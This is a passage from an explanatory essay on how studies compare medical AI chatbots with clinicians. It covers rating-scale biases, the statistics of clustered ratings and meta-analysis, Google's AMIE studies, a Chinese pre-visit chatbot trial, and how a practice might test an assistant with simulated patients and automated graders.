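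A scale for "the quality of information provided" gives no credit for a reply that consists of questions. Suppose the 58-year-old woman with the tight chest posts her six words, and a doctor writes back, "Does it come on when you climb stairs, and does it go when you stop?" Her answers would do more to narrow the diagnosis than any information the doctor could give her at that point. But the reply provides no information, so a conscientious rater might give it 1 out of 5, and give 4 to an accurate list of six causes that doesn't help her find out which one she has.

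Measures of emotion have the same fault. Burns and colleagues labelled the emotion in every sentence, and 13 of the physicians' 100 replies contained only neutral statements, compared with one of Gemini's and none of ChatGPT's. They suggest this is partly because the physicians' replies were short and often made up of follow-up questions. A doctor who asks in the first message when the pain started may express sympathy in the second, which the study did not include.

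Burns and colleagues did not count the replies that were mainly questions, so the size of the problem on that website is unknown. In the Reddit study it was small. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information from their replication, because these implied that the conversation continued. Only 12 of the original 195 replies did this. Even if the physicians lost all 36 evaluations of those replies, removing them would lower the preference for ChatGPT only from 78.6% to about 77%.

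The forum format had already removed most of the questioning, since 182 of the 195 exchanges consisted of one post and one reply, and doctors who may never hear from the person again have little reason to ask anything. Penalties for asking questions therefore don't explain why ChatGPT won. The study compared doctors and ChatGPT on a task that rarely involves history-taking, checking understanding or following up, so it can't show which would do these better.

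Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, also pointed out in comments for the Science Media Centre that ratings like these could easily become part of a chatbot's training. That would strengthen the tendency to answer before asking questions, which Zhang and colleagues tried to correct by scoring later turns of the conversation.

Letting people rate the exchange after they have answered some questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can produce the opposite error. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before recommending anything. The researchers planted a mistake in two of the three recommendations each person received. In the smart lock task, for example, the recommendation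 had to include installation within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time examining the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including any mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. None of the decisions were medical, and people may check advice about their heart more carefully than advice about a lock. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat feeling understood as evidence that the assistant understood or that its advice was right.

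### How much 585 ratings can tell

The interval around the 78.6% is a little too narrow. For 585 independent judgements, the standard error is √(0.786 × 0.214 / 585), or 1.7 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives about 75% to 82%, close to the published interval. But the judgements aren't independent, because three people read each pair of replies, and if the physician's reply was careless, all three probably noticed.

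Researchers who survey several patients from each of many clinics have the same problem, because patients at one clinic tend to be alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group is identical and measuring a second person adds nothing. The usual correction, as given in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, is to calculate a design effect:

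design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of ratings per question, and ICC is the correlation between ratings of the same question. With three ratings per question and a correlation of 0.5 (a guess), the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 585 ratings then carry as much information as about 293 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 2.4 points and the interval widens to about 74% to 83%. If the three evaluators always agreed, the 585 ratings would be equivalent to 195 independent ones, and the interval would be 73% to 84%.

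The small number of evaluators matters more. If the five shared the work equally, each made 117 judgements, and one who liked long replies would have favoured ChatGPT repeatedly. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 116 × 0.1 = 12.6. That leaves the equivalent of 46 independent ratings and a much wider interval of roughly 67% to 90%. The formula is only approximate with so few people, but the whole interval is still well above 50%.

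The study of glucose monitors used a better method, a mixed-effects model, which accounts for related ratings. The assistant led by 0.78 points, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.87. Ayers and colleagues also averaged the three scores for each question before comparing quality and empathy, which deals with the first problem but not the second.

These evaluators did prefer ChatGPT's replies, and critics who dismiss that preference as a statistical accident are wrong. Ten thousand more ratings of the same kind would still measure only whose single message a professional would rather read, though more precisely.

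### What pooling can fix

By 2026, there were enough of these studies to combine. Richter and colleagues found ten that compared LLMs with clinicians or other standard communication, and pooled the empathy ratings from four. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

*d* = (average for AI − average for clinicians) / standard deviation of the ratings

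The AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher than the clinicians' replies (pooled *d* = 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 76% of the time.

It is unclear which four studies produced the published figure of 1.02. Richter and colleagues list the studies by Ayers, Armbruster, Maida and He in their methods, but in their results they replace Ayers with a study by Yan, which found almost no difference in empathy. Howcroft and colleagues calculated *d* for the first four as 1.91, 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80, a simple average of 1.08. Replacing Ayers's 1.91 with zero, to approximate Yan's result, lowers the average to 0.60. The published figure is much closer to 1.08, so either Richter and colleagues included the Ayers study or the two teams calculated the effects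 differently.

The larger review by Howcroft and colleagues is a better guide. It pooled 13 studies and found a *d* of 0.87 (0.54 to 1.20). Individual results ranged from −0.99, which clearly favored the clinicians, to 2.08. *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between studies is beyond what chance would produce, was 97%, so the average doesn't describe any particular setting well.

Some of the lower results came from the more realistic or careful designs. Professionals replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 reviewed studies. AI scored higher in one (*d* = 0.48), and dermatologists beat GPT-3.5 in the other (*d* = −0.99). Only one study used a validated empathy questionnaire, and its *d* was 0.15. All three results were well below the average, as one would expect if the usual design favours chatbots. But three studies are too few to prove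 that better designs shrink the gap, and these three differed in many other ways.

Pooling would not correct that. The handbook for systematic reviews from Cochrane distinguishes imprecision, the random error that makes repeated studies scatter, from bias, the systematic error that makes them wrong on average. Suppose each study's result is the true difference *θ*, plus a bias *B* that all the studies share, plus a random error *eᵢ* of its own. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average, with weight *wᵢ* for each study:

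pooled result = Σ*wᵢ*(*θ* + *B* + *eᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ* = *θ* + *B* + Σ*wᵢeᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

With more studies, the last term shrinks towards zero because the random errors cancel out, but *B* stays the same size.

In an invented example, AI replies are truly better by 0.3 standard deviations, and the studies' shared design adds another 0.7 to the measured difference. Each study has a standard error of 0.4, and for simplicity the random errors cancel exactly.

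| Studies pooled | Result | 95% confidence interval | Includes the true 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.22 to 1.78 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.61 to 1.39 | No |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.80 to 1.20 | No |

Combining 16 studies with the same bias makes the wrong answer look almost certain, whereas a reader of the single study would know that the true difference might be small. *I*² would not reveal the bias, because it reflects disagreement between studies and a bias they all share doesn't make them disagree. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that a meta-analysis can "mislead seriously" if reviewers don't consider the studies' designs and biases.

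Pooling studies helps when their biases differ. If one study's raters favour long replies and another's dislike them, the errors partly cancel. The real studies used different specialties, raters and models, so their biases are not identical. But nearly all of them had observers rate written text, and Richter and colleagues report that all ten of theirs examined one-time exchanges or written scenarios.

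The few results from longer exchanges are mixed. In Yan's study of bowel disease, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors, and worse overall, in excerpts from consultations with several turns. In real-time dermatology chats that Li and colleagues analysed, the clinicians used more empathetic language overall than Google's Med-PaLM 2, though the model's replies contained more expressions of compassion. But at a hospital reception desk in China, a GPT-3.5 system that answered patients' spoken questions under human supervision scored higher for empathy than the nurses.

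## Judging studies that compare whole conversations

In a study of whole consultations, a good question can earn credit because the patient gets to answer it. Most studies of this kind test AMIE, a system Google built specifically to interview patients.

### How AMIE runs a consultation

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe the version that interviewed patients at a Boston clinic. While it talks, AMIE keeps updating a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of facts it still lacks and a draft plan. The conversation has five phases, each with its own instructions:

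1. Intake: AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History: it asks questions based on its current list of diagnoses and the gaps in what it knows, without a fixed script.
3. Validation: it asks more questions to separate the remaining diagnoses, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. Assessment: it presents possible diagnoses and next steps for the patient to discuss with a doctor.
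5. Wrap-up: it confirms that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient wants to stop.

A search summary doesn't list the facts that are missing. For the woman whose chest feels tight, AMIE could list whether effort brings on the tightness as a missing fact, and then ask her.

AMIE is therefore the strongest counterexample to any general claim that AI can't take a history, summarise it for the patient to correct or check the patient's understanding. It is weaker evidence that AI can set an agenda, because its intake phase looks for one main complaint. Confirming understanding can also mean anything from teach-back to asking "Is that clear?"

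An early version of AMIE needed a lot of special training. It interviewed simulated patients, a critic model commented on each conversation, and the improved conversations became training material for the next round. The Boston version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, with no medical training of its own. Google shaped its behaviour through instructions, which it refined using clinicians' comments and simulated conversations. Other companies could probably get much of the same behaviour from their own chatbots.

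### Typed consultations with patient actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* compared the early version of AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Its format came from a medical school exam in which students interview actors playing patients from a script. For each of 159 cases, a patient actor had one typed consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then judged the conversations, diagnoses and plans.

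The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE was also more likely to list the right diagnosis and more likely to rank it first.

To find out where this advantage came from, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had therefore collected the necessary facts, and AMIE made better use of them. The actors also wrote about as many words to the doctors as to AMIE. This is good evidence that AMIE interviewed as well as the doctors, but not that it interviewed better. An automatic grader scored this part of the study and may have missed small differences.

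AMIE wrote longer messages than the doctors did, as chatbots usually do. The researchers acknowledge that the extra length may have raised its empathy ratings.

### Treatment over several visits

On 17 June 2026, *Nature* published a study of a version of AMIE that manages an illness from one visit to the next (Nature Asia, 2026). *From diagnosis to treatment* (Liévin and Palepu, 2025) describes the two agents it uses. One talks to the patient. The other, which is slower, consults guidelines and works out which tests, treatments and follow-up the patient needs.

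The second agent selects documents from a collection that includes guidance from NICE, the body that sets standards for care in England, and BMJ Best Practice. It then reads hundreds of pages at once, along with the conversations from every visit. It drafts several plans and merges them into one with citations. A basic retrieval-based assistant pastes in a few matching passages. AMIE can take in far more text because its base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accepts up to two million tokens (short pieces of text), about 250 times as many as the model behind the early version.

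In the notation used earlier for a search summary, the input is now the whole conversation instead of the typed question:

plan = LLM(*conversation*, *guidelines*)

The plan can therefore take account of the stairs, the three weeks and the brother. This version of AMIE both interviews and retrieves. The plan can lag a few turns behind the conversation, so AMIE computes a final one at the end.

The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each spread over several typed visits with patient actors. Google reported that AMIE matched the doctors in overall management reasoning. Specialists rated its treatment plans as more precise. AMIE also did better than doctors on the harder questions in a new test of medication knowledge, though Google's own model drafted the questions and pharmacists then revised them.

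*Nature* also published its referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*, which includes several reasons for caution about these results. One referee pointed out that the guidelines were British while the doctors worked in India and Canada. A doctor who correctly followed Canadian guidance could lose marks, so AMIE's lead on using guidelines is hard to interpret.

Another referee, a physician, read two sample cases and thought one of the doctors was a poor standard for comparison. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, this doctor reached a conclusion without asking anything further. Two cases are too few to judge all 21 doctors, but if many of them behaved like this, AMIE would look better than it should. The same referee also tried AMIE and found it slow. It asked many questions, as a medical student might, but few that would help narrow the diagnosis.

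The referee who raised the British guidelines also asked how much AMIE's special design contributed. Google reran the study with simulated patients, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model, did substantially better without the AMIE design than the older model did with it. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from the general model. But ordinary chatbots built on such models often give advice before asking any questions, so they may be able to interview well but need instructions to do so.

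### Typing and tidy patients

Doctors rarely interview patients by live text chat, so both studies put them in an unfamiliar setting. In the first study, the doctors had two practice sessions and no formal training. Typing doesn't seem to have stopped them from getting the facts, since AMIE could diagnose the cases from their transcripts, but it probably lowered their ratings for warmth. When Google later tested AMIE by video, the actors rated it and the doctors almost equally for rapport, a much smaller gap than in the typed study. The video test used a different version of AMIE and different doctors, so the change may not be due to video alone.

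The other common objection is that actors played the patients, and actors give tidier answers than real patients do. AMIE and the doctors met the same actors, so tidy answers can't by themselves explain why AMIE did better. But tidy answers make both look more accurate than they would be with real patients, and they hide any difference in how well each gets facts from someone who is confused or frightened.

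There is some evidence that relying on simulated patients matters. One *Nature* referee called a case of phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, "really contrived" because the disease seldom presents so obviously. In simulations for the first study, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when patients had low English literacy. Only ten of that study's 159 cases were designed mainly around patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although much of primary care consists of ruling out disease. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) also notes that reliance on simulations limits what the *Nature* study can establish.

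### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice in Boston chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. The doctor received a summary and the transcript, which included AMIE's possible diagnoses. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

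A physician watched every conversation through screen sharing and had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused significant distress, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None had to be stopped. Two patients then missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis.

Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues gives these results:

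| Part of AMIE's list | Cases where it included the final diagnosis or something very close |
|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| First three | 73 of 98 (75%) |
| First seven | 88 of 98 (90%) |

The 90% is a good result for a system that couldn't examine patients or read their records, but it allows seven guesses. The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases it rested on a clinician's judgement because no test confirmed it, and many of the doctors had seen AMIE's list before the appointment. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions, AMIE would have been scored as correct even if the suggestion was wrong. This probably had only a modest effect, because AMIE's accuracy was not clearly lower in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

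AMIE's confidence didn't indicate whether its diagnosis was right. In the successful conversations, its list of possible diagnoses was already much better after the first turn than in the unsuccessful ones, and it improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, further questions didn't improve the list, but AMIE's confidence rose. A clinic therefore couldn't use AMIE's confidence to choose which transcripts a doctor should check.

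Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without being told whose they were. They found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). One likely reason is that AMIE had less information. For example, a doctor who has pressed on a patient's belly may be able to leave out a scan that AMIE would still recommend.

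The study doesn't show that AMIE equals a doctor. With only 98 cases, it could have missed a real difference. The doctors also had AMIE's transcript, along with the patient's records and an examination, so the study compared AMIE alone with doctors who could use its work. We don't know how the same doctors would have done without the transcript.

The raters could also often tell whose work they were judging. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters guessed in 84% of cases and that the rate of correct guesses was "only 59%". If both figures are shares of all the cases, as the wording suggests, about 70% of the guesses were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. All eight raters were co-authors of the paper.

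### What patients and doctors thought of it

The raters judged most of AMIE's conversations favourably. They found the family history inadequate in four cases, and in another 43 they found it acceptable that AMIE had left out the family history. Leaving it out makes sense for a sprained ankle, but for the woman with the tight chest it would have meant missing her brother's heart attack.

Patients rated AMIE lower than the physicians did on all four measures that both groups rated, including empathy. They also tended to give lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private information at stake, so their ratings are a poor guide to this kind of trust. Most patients were still willing to use AMIE again.

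The doctors returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Of the other 44 visits, they found the material helpful for preparing in 33, and they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Some told interviewers that they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do.

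This is encouraging, because it would give doctors more time for the parts of a consultation that they often skip. But the study can't fully support Google's headline about improving relationships between patients and physicians, because it had no comparison group to show whether these visits went better than they would have without AMIE. The interviews with doctors also covered only the ten who had seen the most patients in the study.

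### The patients who were left out

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. From these visits, 140 patients met the criteria and agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation with AMIE, and 100 finished one. The analysis included 98 patients, about 7% of the scheduled visits.

The study accepted only patients who had a single complaint that staff had already judged not to be an emergency, spoke English as their main language, and had a laptop or desktop computer. It excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines and illnesses.

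These rules were sensible for a first study, but they excluded many of the people who are hardest to interview. They also failed to screen out two people who really wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy or mental health, because their charts gave a different reason for the visit. Both had to leave partway through. Agenda-setting is meant to bring out concerns like these, and in both cases the conversation with AMIE did so.

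The patients' ratings also reflect more than AMIE's performance. After each conversation, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes before the patient filled in the survey. A worried patient may have felt reassured by the physician and given AMIE the credit. Participants were also paid $25, later raised to $50, and knew that someone was watching.

After 50 conversations, AMIE had become too slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the overall results are an average of two systems, each used with about 50 patients.

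Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The researchers registered their plans in advance and reported results unfavorable to AMIE, such as the low trust and the less practical plans. An independent team should still repeat the study before a clinic relies on it.

### What no safety stops can show

No safety stops in 98 conversations sounds very safe, but a fairly common problem can fail to appear in a sample of that size. Suppose the true chance of a stop is *p* in each conversation. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

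(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations with no stops | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 98 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The true rate in the Boston study may be far below 3%. If it were 3% and applied to everyone, the clinic's 1,452 visits would have led to about 44 stops. The first row also matters, because each of the two Gemini models had only about 50 conversations.

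The limit applies only to patients like those in the study. None of them was sent to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise someone who needed it. AMIE could also make mistakes without being stopped, because a supervisor could let a conversation continue and correct them afterwards.

Reports differ on how often supervisors corrected or added to a conversation. The preprint describes three such conversations. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as if it were still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covered the *Lancet* version, reports up to six. The journal's count should take precedence over the preprint's.

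Six in 98 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. This rate is more informative than the absence of stops, because two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies. One filled a gap in the history and the other filled a gap in the safety-netting, and someone using a chatbot at home has no supervisor to fill either.

### Randomised trials of interviews before a visit

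A randomised trial can provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. The largest one found, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called PreA in China. PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small general model. It took a history, suggested one to three diagnoses and some tests, and wrote a report for the specialist to read before seeing the patient.

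The trial analysed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals. Some used PreA alone, some used it with help from staff and some didn't use it. These are the results for patients who used it alone:

| | Without PreA | With PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the specialist's consultation | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of care coordination (1–5) | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.0 |

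Help from staff made no clear difference, so most patients could evidently manage the chatbot themselves.

The large gain in care coordination is less impressive than it looks. Basu (2026), in a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that specialists in the comparison group received a report containing only the patient's age and sex. Almost any history, even one from a paper questionnaire, would be more useful. Patients and specialists also knew whether PreA had been used, which may have affected their ratings. The time saved is the most reliable result because it came from hospital records.

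The saving is not necessarily good for patients. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, according to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, so the whole process took them about 6.6 minutes instead of 4.4. More of that time may have gone into the history, which could be a benefit when a specialist has only four minutes. But a doctor with so little time might do better to use the saved minute to explain the plan or check that the patient has understood.

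The trial measured time and people's experiences, but not whether diagnoses were correct, whether patients had to come back or whether anyone came to harm. The researchers compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes and found outright disagreement in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but many notes were missing. Agreement with a doctor who has read the report is also weak evidence that the report was right.

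A smaller experiment before the trial may be more useful to people who build these systems. The researchers trained another version of PreA on conversations between local doctors and patients, then tested both versions on simulated patients. The one trained on the conversations did worse, offering no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failing to suggest a needed test in 39%, much as busy doctors do. This result is preliminary because the patients were simulated, but it is plausible. Doctors often leave out questions and explanations, so a chatbot trained to imitate ordinary consultations is likely to leave them out too.

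Chen (2025) registered a trial at another Chinese hospital, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, in which some patients get access to an LLM before their appointment. The trial examines how this affects doctors' decisions and their conversations with patients.

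## Testing whether an assistant does what a clinician does

Suppose a family practice is considering putting an assistant on its website for people with new symptoms. The manager has read that doctors liked a chatbot's written replies and that an interviewing system did well with actors. Neither result shows whether this product would find out about the stairs from one of the practice's own patients, but the practice can run its own test.

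### The use and the comparison

The manager should start by writing down who will use the assistant, when, and what they would do without it. The last of these is the comparator. Someone with a tight chest at midnight would probably use a search engine or wait until morning, so the assistant should be compared with those options, not with a doctor who has 20 minutes to spare. If it would replace a nurse on the telephone, it should be compared with a nurse working by telephone as usual. An assistant that interviews patients before a visit should have to do better than a decent paper questionnaire.

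An assistant may perform better than a search engine but worse than a nurse. A practice with no nurse line could reasonably approve such an assistant, but a practice planning to close its nurse line should not.

The manager also needs to choose the main measure and the passing score before seeing any results. Otherwise, a product that fails on one measure can usually pass on another.

### Cases with a decisive fact

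It helps to write test cases in pairs that open with the same words but differ in a decisive fact, meaning one that changes the right advice. For example, "Why does my chest feel tight?" could be asked by a 58-year-old whose tightness starts on the stairs in one case, and by a 19-year-old who took up weightlifting on Monday in the other. An assistant that gives both the same advice gets at least one wrong, so it can't pass by sending everybody to hospital.

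Two or three clinicians should separately write down their advice for each case, with and without the fact. If their advice stays the same, the fact isn't decisive and the case needs rewriting.

The case writer then splits the story into single facts and decides when the patient reveals each one, much as *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) did for its simulated patients. The woman might volunteer the tightness, mention the stairs only if asked what brings it on, and say no if asked about "chest pain". She can describe her symptoms vaguely, a trait that *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) built into its simulated patients, but she shouldn't name the disease. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, forbids its simulated patients to use diagnostic terms. The practice should keep its cases off the internet, because future models may be trained on them.

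### Who plays the patient

| Patient | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Cheap, and easy to rerun after an update | Too cooperative |
| Actor | Realistic, and follows the script | Takes time and money to recruit and train |
| Member of the public with a script | Reads and types like a real user | Has nothing at stake |
| Real patient | Has real symptoms, memories and fears | Needs supervision |

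The best measurement of how much LLMs inflate a system's results when they play its users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 LLMs play customers in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with LLMs. The LLMs were more polite and gave more details up front. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

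That gap probably runs in the same direction in medicine, but its size may differ, because describing an illness is not much like booking a flight or returning goods. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing as one of the most common problems with LLM patients. Oversharing spoils a test of history-taking because the patient volunteers facts that the assistant was supposed to ask for.

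LLM patients also talk differently from actors. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs the questions that clinicians had asked actors playing patients with breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close with 13.2, but several models used about three times as many words as the actors, and one used 89.7. All ten hesitated less than the actors and kept more closely to the question. Keeping to the question could make a test harder in one way, since a patient who wanders off it may mention her brother without being asked.

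Builders can make simulated patients more difficult. In *VeriSim* (2026), Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues gave each patient two communication problems, such as poor memory and anxiety. The accuracy of seven open models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and conversations became 34 to 55% longer. An LLM told to act confused may invent symptoms, so a second program checked each reply against the patient's record, and the LLM playing the patient wasn't given the diagnosis.

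Difficult simulated patients are not necessarily realistic, though. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it act more like a person, some of its behavior improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

It therefore makes sense to screen products with LLM patients first and then have people repeat a smaller set of cases. Zhou and colleagues recommend including both easy and hard tasks in that set and reporting whether the products still rank in the same order. Clinicians should talk to a few of the simulated patients before anyone trusts them. Jang and colleagues had two emergency physicians talk to 48 of the simulated patients in their discharge test, and Jang's team describes the whole test as a screening step before human evaluation.

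Actors are better when a case depends on a precise script, such as one that includes a false denial, while members of the public are better for finding out whether people notice the assistant's questions.

Testing with real patients comes last, and the Boston study of AMIE is a good model for how to begin. Brodeur and colleagues started with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned while staff reviewed every transcript. A physician also supervised every conversation. That is expensive, but a practice that can't afford it for 20 patients should hesitate to offer the assistant to thousands. With real patients, nobody knows the decisive fact in advance, so the practice has to check what the doctor later learned that the assistant had missed.

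### The scoring sheet

Two clinicians score each transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements. For every pass, they copy out the lines that earned it.

| Behaviour | Pass condition | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding all the concerns | Asks what else the person wants to discuss before giving routine advice, and returns to each concern | "Anything else I can help with?" at the end |
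| Taking the history | Obtains the decisive fact and gives the advice that fits it | Ten questions that leave the advice unchanged |
| Summarising | States what it has understood and accepts corrections | Repeating the opening message |
| Responding to worry | Asks about or acknowledges the worry written into the case | "I'm sorry to hear that", then five paragraphs |
| Checking understanding | Asks what the person will do, and corrects the mistake in the reply | "Does that make sense?" |
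| Deciding together | Says there is a choice and uses the person's preference | A list of options |
| Safety-netting | Names a change to watch for, a time limit and where to go | "If symptoms worsen" |
| Judging urgency | Recommends care as soon as the clinicians advised, and no sooner than needed | Emergency warnings for everyone |

A question counts only if its answer changes the advice. If the assistant asks the woman about stairs, hears that they bring on the tightness and then lists the same six causes, it fails. Without this rule, a product could improve its score just by asking more questions. The coverage score that Sun and colleagues used does not penalise extra questions. That suited their purpose, but an assistant could score higher on it by exhausting its users, so the practice should also report the number of questions.

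A script for testing teach-back has to include a mistake for the assistant to correct. The actor playing the man with the brown inhaler says he'll use it "morning and night if my chest gets tight". The assistant passes if it notices the "if" and explains that he needs the inhaler every day. If it replies "Great, you've got it", it fails, even though it asked the right question.

Some rows won't apply to every case, because not every case involves a choice or a worry. Adding the rows into one total would be a mistake, since a good summary doesn't make up for a missed heart attack. The manager could require a minimum score for history-taking and urgency, then use the other rows to choose between products that reach it.

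Scorers shouldn't know who conducted each conversation, but this is hard to arrange. Researchers in Boston cut AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses to the same length and used an LLM to put their plans into one format. They checked 270 of the results by hand, but raters could still often guess the source. Yes-or-no conditions reduce the resulting bias, because a scorer who recognises a chatbot still has to find a line that meets the condition, such as a question about the stairs.

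### What people understood and did

An assistant can pass every item on the scoring sheet even if its user only skims the replies and doesn't act on them. After the conversation, a tester should hide the screen and ask the user what they will do, when they will do it, and what would make them call for help. The scorers then compare the answers with the clinicians' advice.

In a test with real patients, a researcher can also call them a week later to ask whether they saw a doctor, took the medicine or got worse. The practice should count everyone who started a conversation, including those who gave up. If 20 of 100 people quit during the questions, excluding them would make a tiresome assistant look better than it is.

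LLM-simulated patients can't supply this evidence. They may generate answers about what they would do, but they have no actual behavior to observe, such as resting or missing work.

### Reading the result

In an invented test, the assistant elicits the decisive fact in 60 of 100 conversations and clinicians elicit it in 75 of 100. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.065

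or 6.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. The clinicians probably did better, but the true gap could be trivial or enormous. If the manager had decided to accept a gap of up to 10 points, this test couldn't settle the matter. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 660 conversations in each group.

The calculation assumes 100 unrelated conversations in each group. Suppose the practice instead wrote only 20 cases and ran each five times. If results for the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the interval widens to between −7 and 37 points. New cases therefore add more information than repeats, though a few repeats help show whether the assistant behaves consistently. The number of clinicians matters for the same reason, since 100 conversations with two nurses are weak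 evidence about other nurses.

Giving both groups the same 100 cases helps make the estimate of the gap more precise. If only the clinicians obtained the fact in 25 cases and only the assistant did in 10, the gap is still 15 points, but the standard error becomes √(25 + 10 − 15² / 100) / 100, or 5.7 points, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 26 points.

The manager should also read the 40 failures, because missing the decisive fact in ten emergencies is much worse than missing it in ten cases of sprained ankle.

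### Automated graders

Clinicians take a long time to read 200 transcripts, so many researchers use an LLM to grade them instead. An LLM can apply the same scoring sheet to thousands of conversations, but its mistakes may favour one side of the comparison.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with clinical experts on German hospital documents. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of the models' verdicts, more often towards the machine-written summary than the human one. When an LLM replaced the experts, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons, and the LLM missed 10.2% of clinical errors. The study used documents, so the rates may differ for transcripts of conversations.

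Choosing a grader from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, graders from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families all preferred a GPT-4 assistant's replies to clinicians' replies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites work that attributes such preferences partly to length and writing style.

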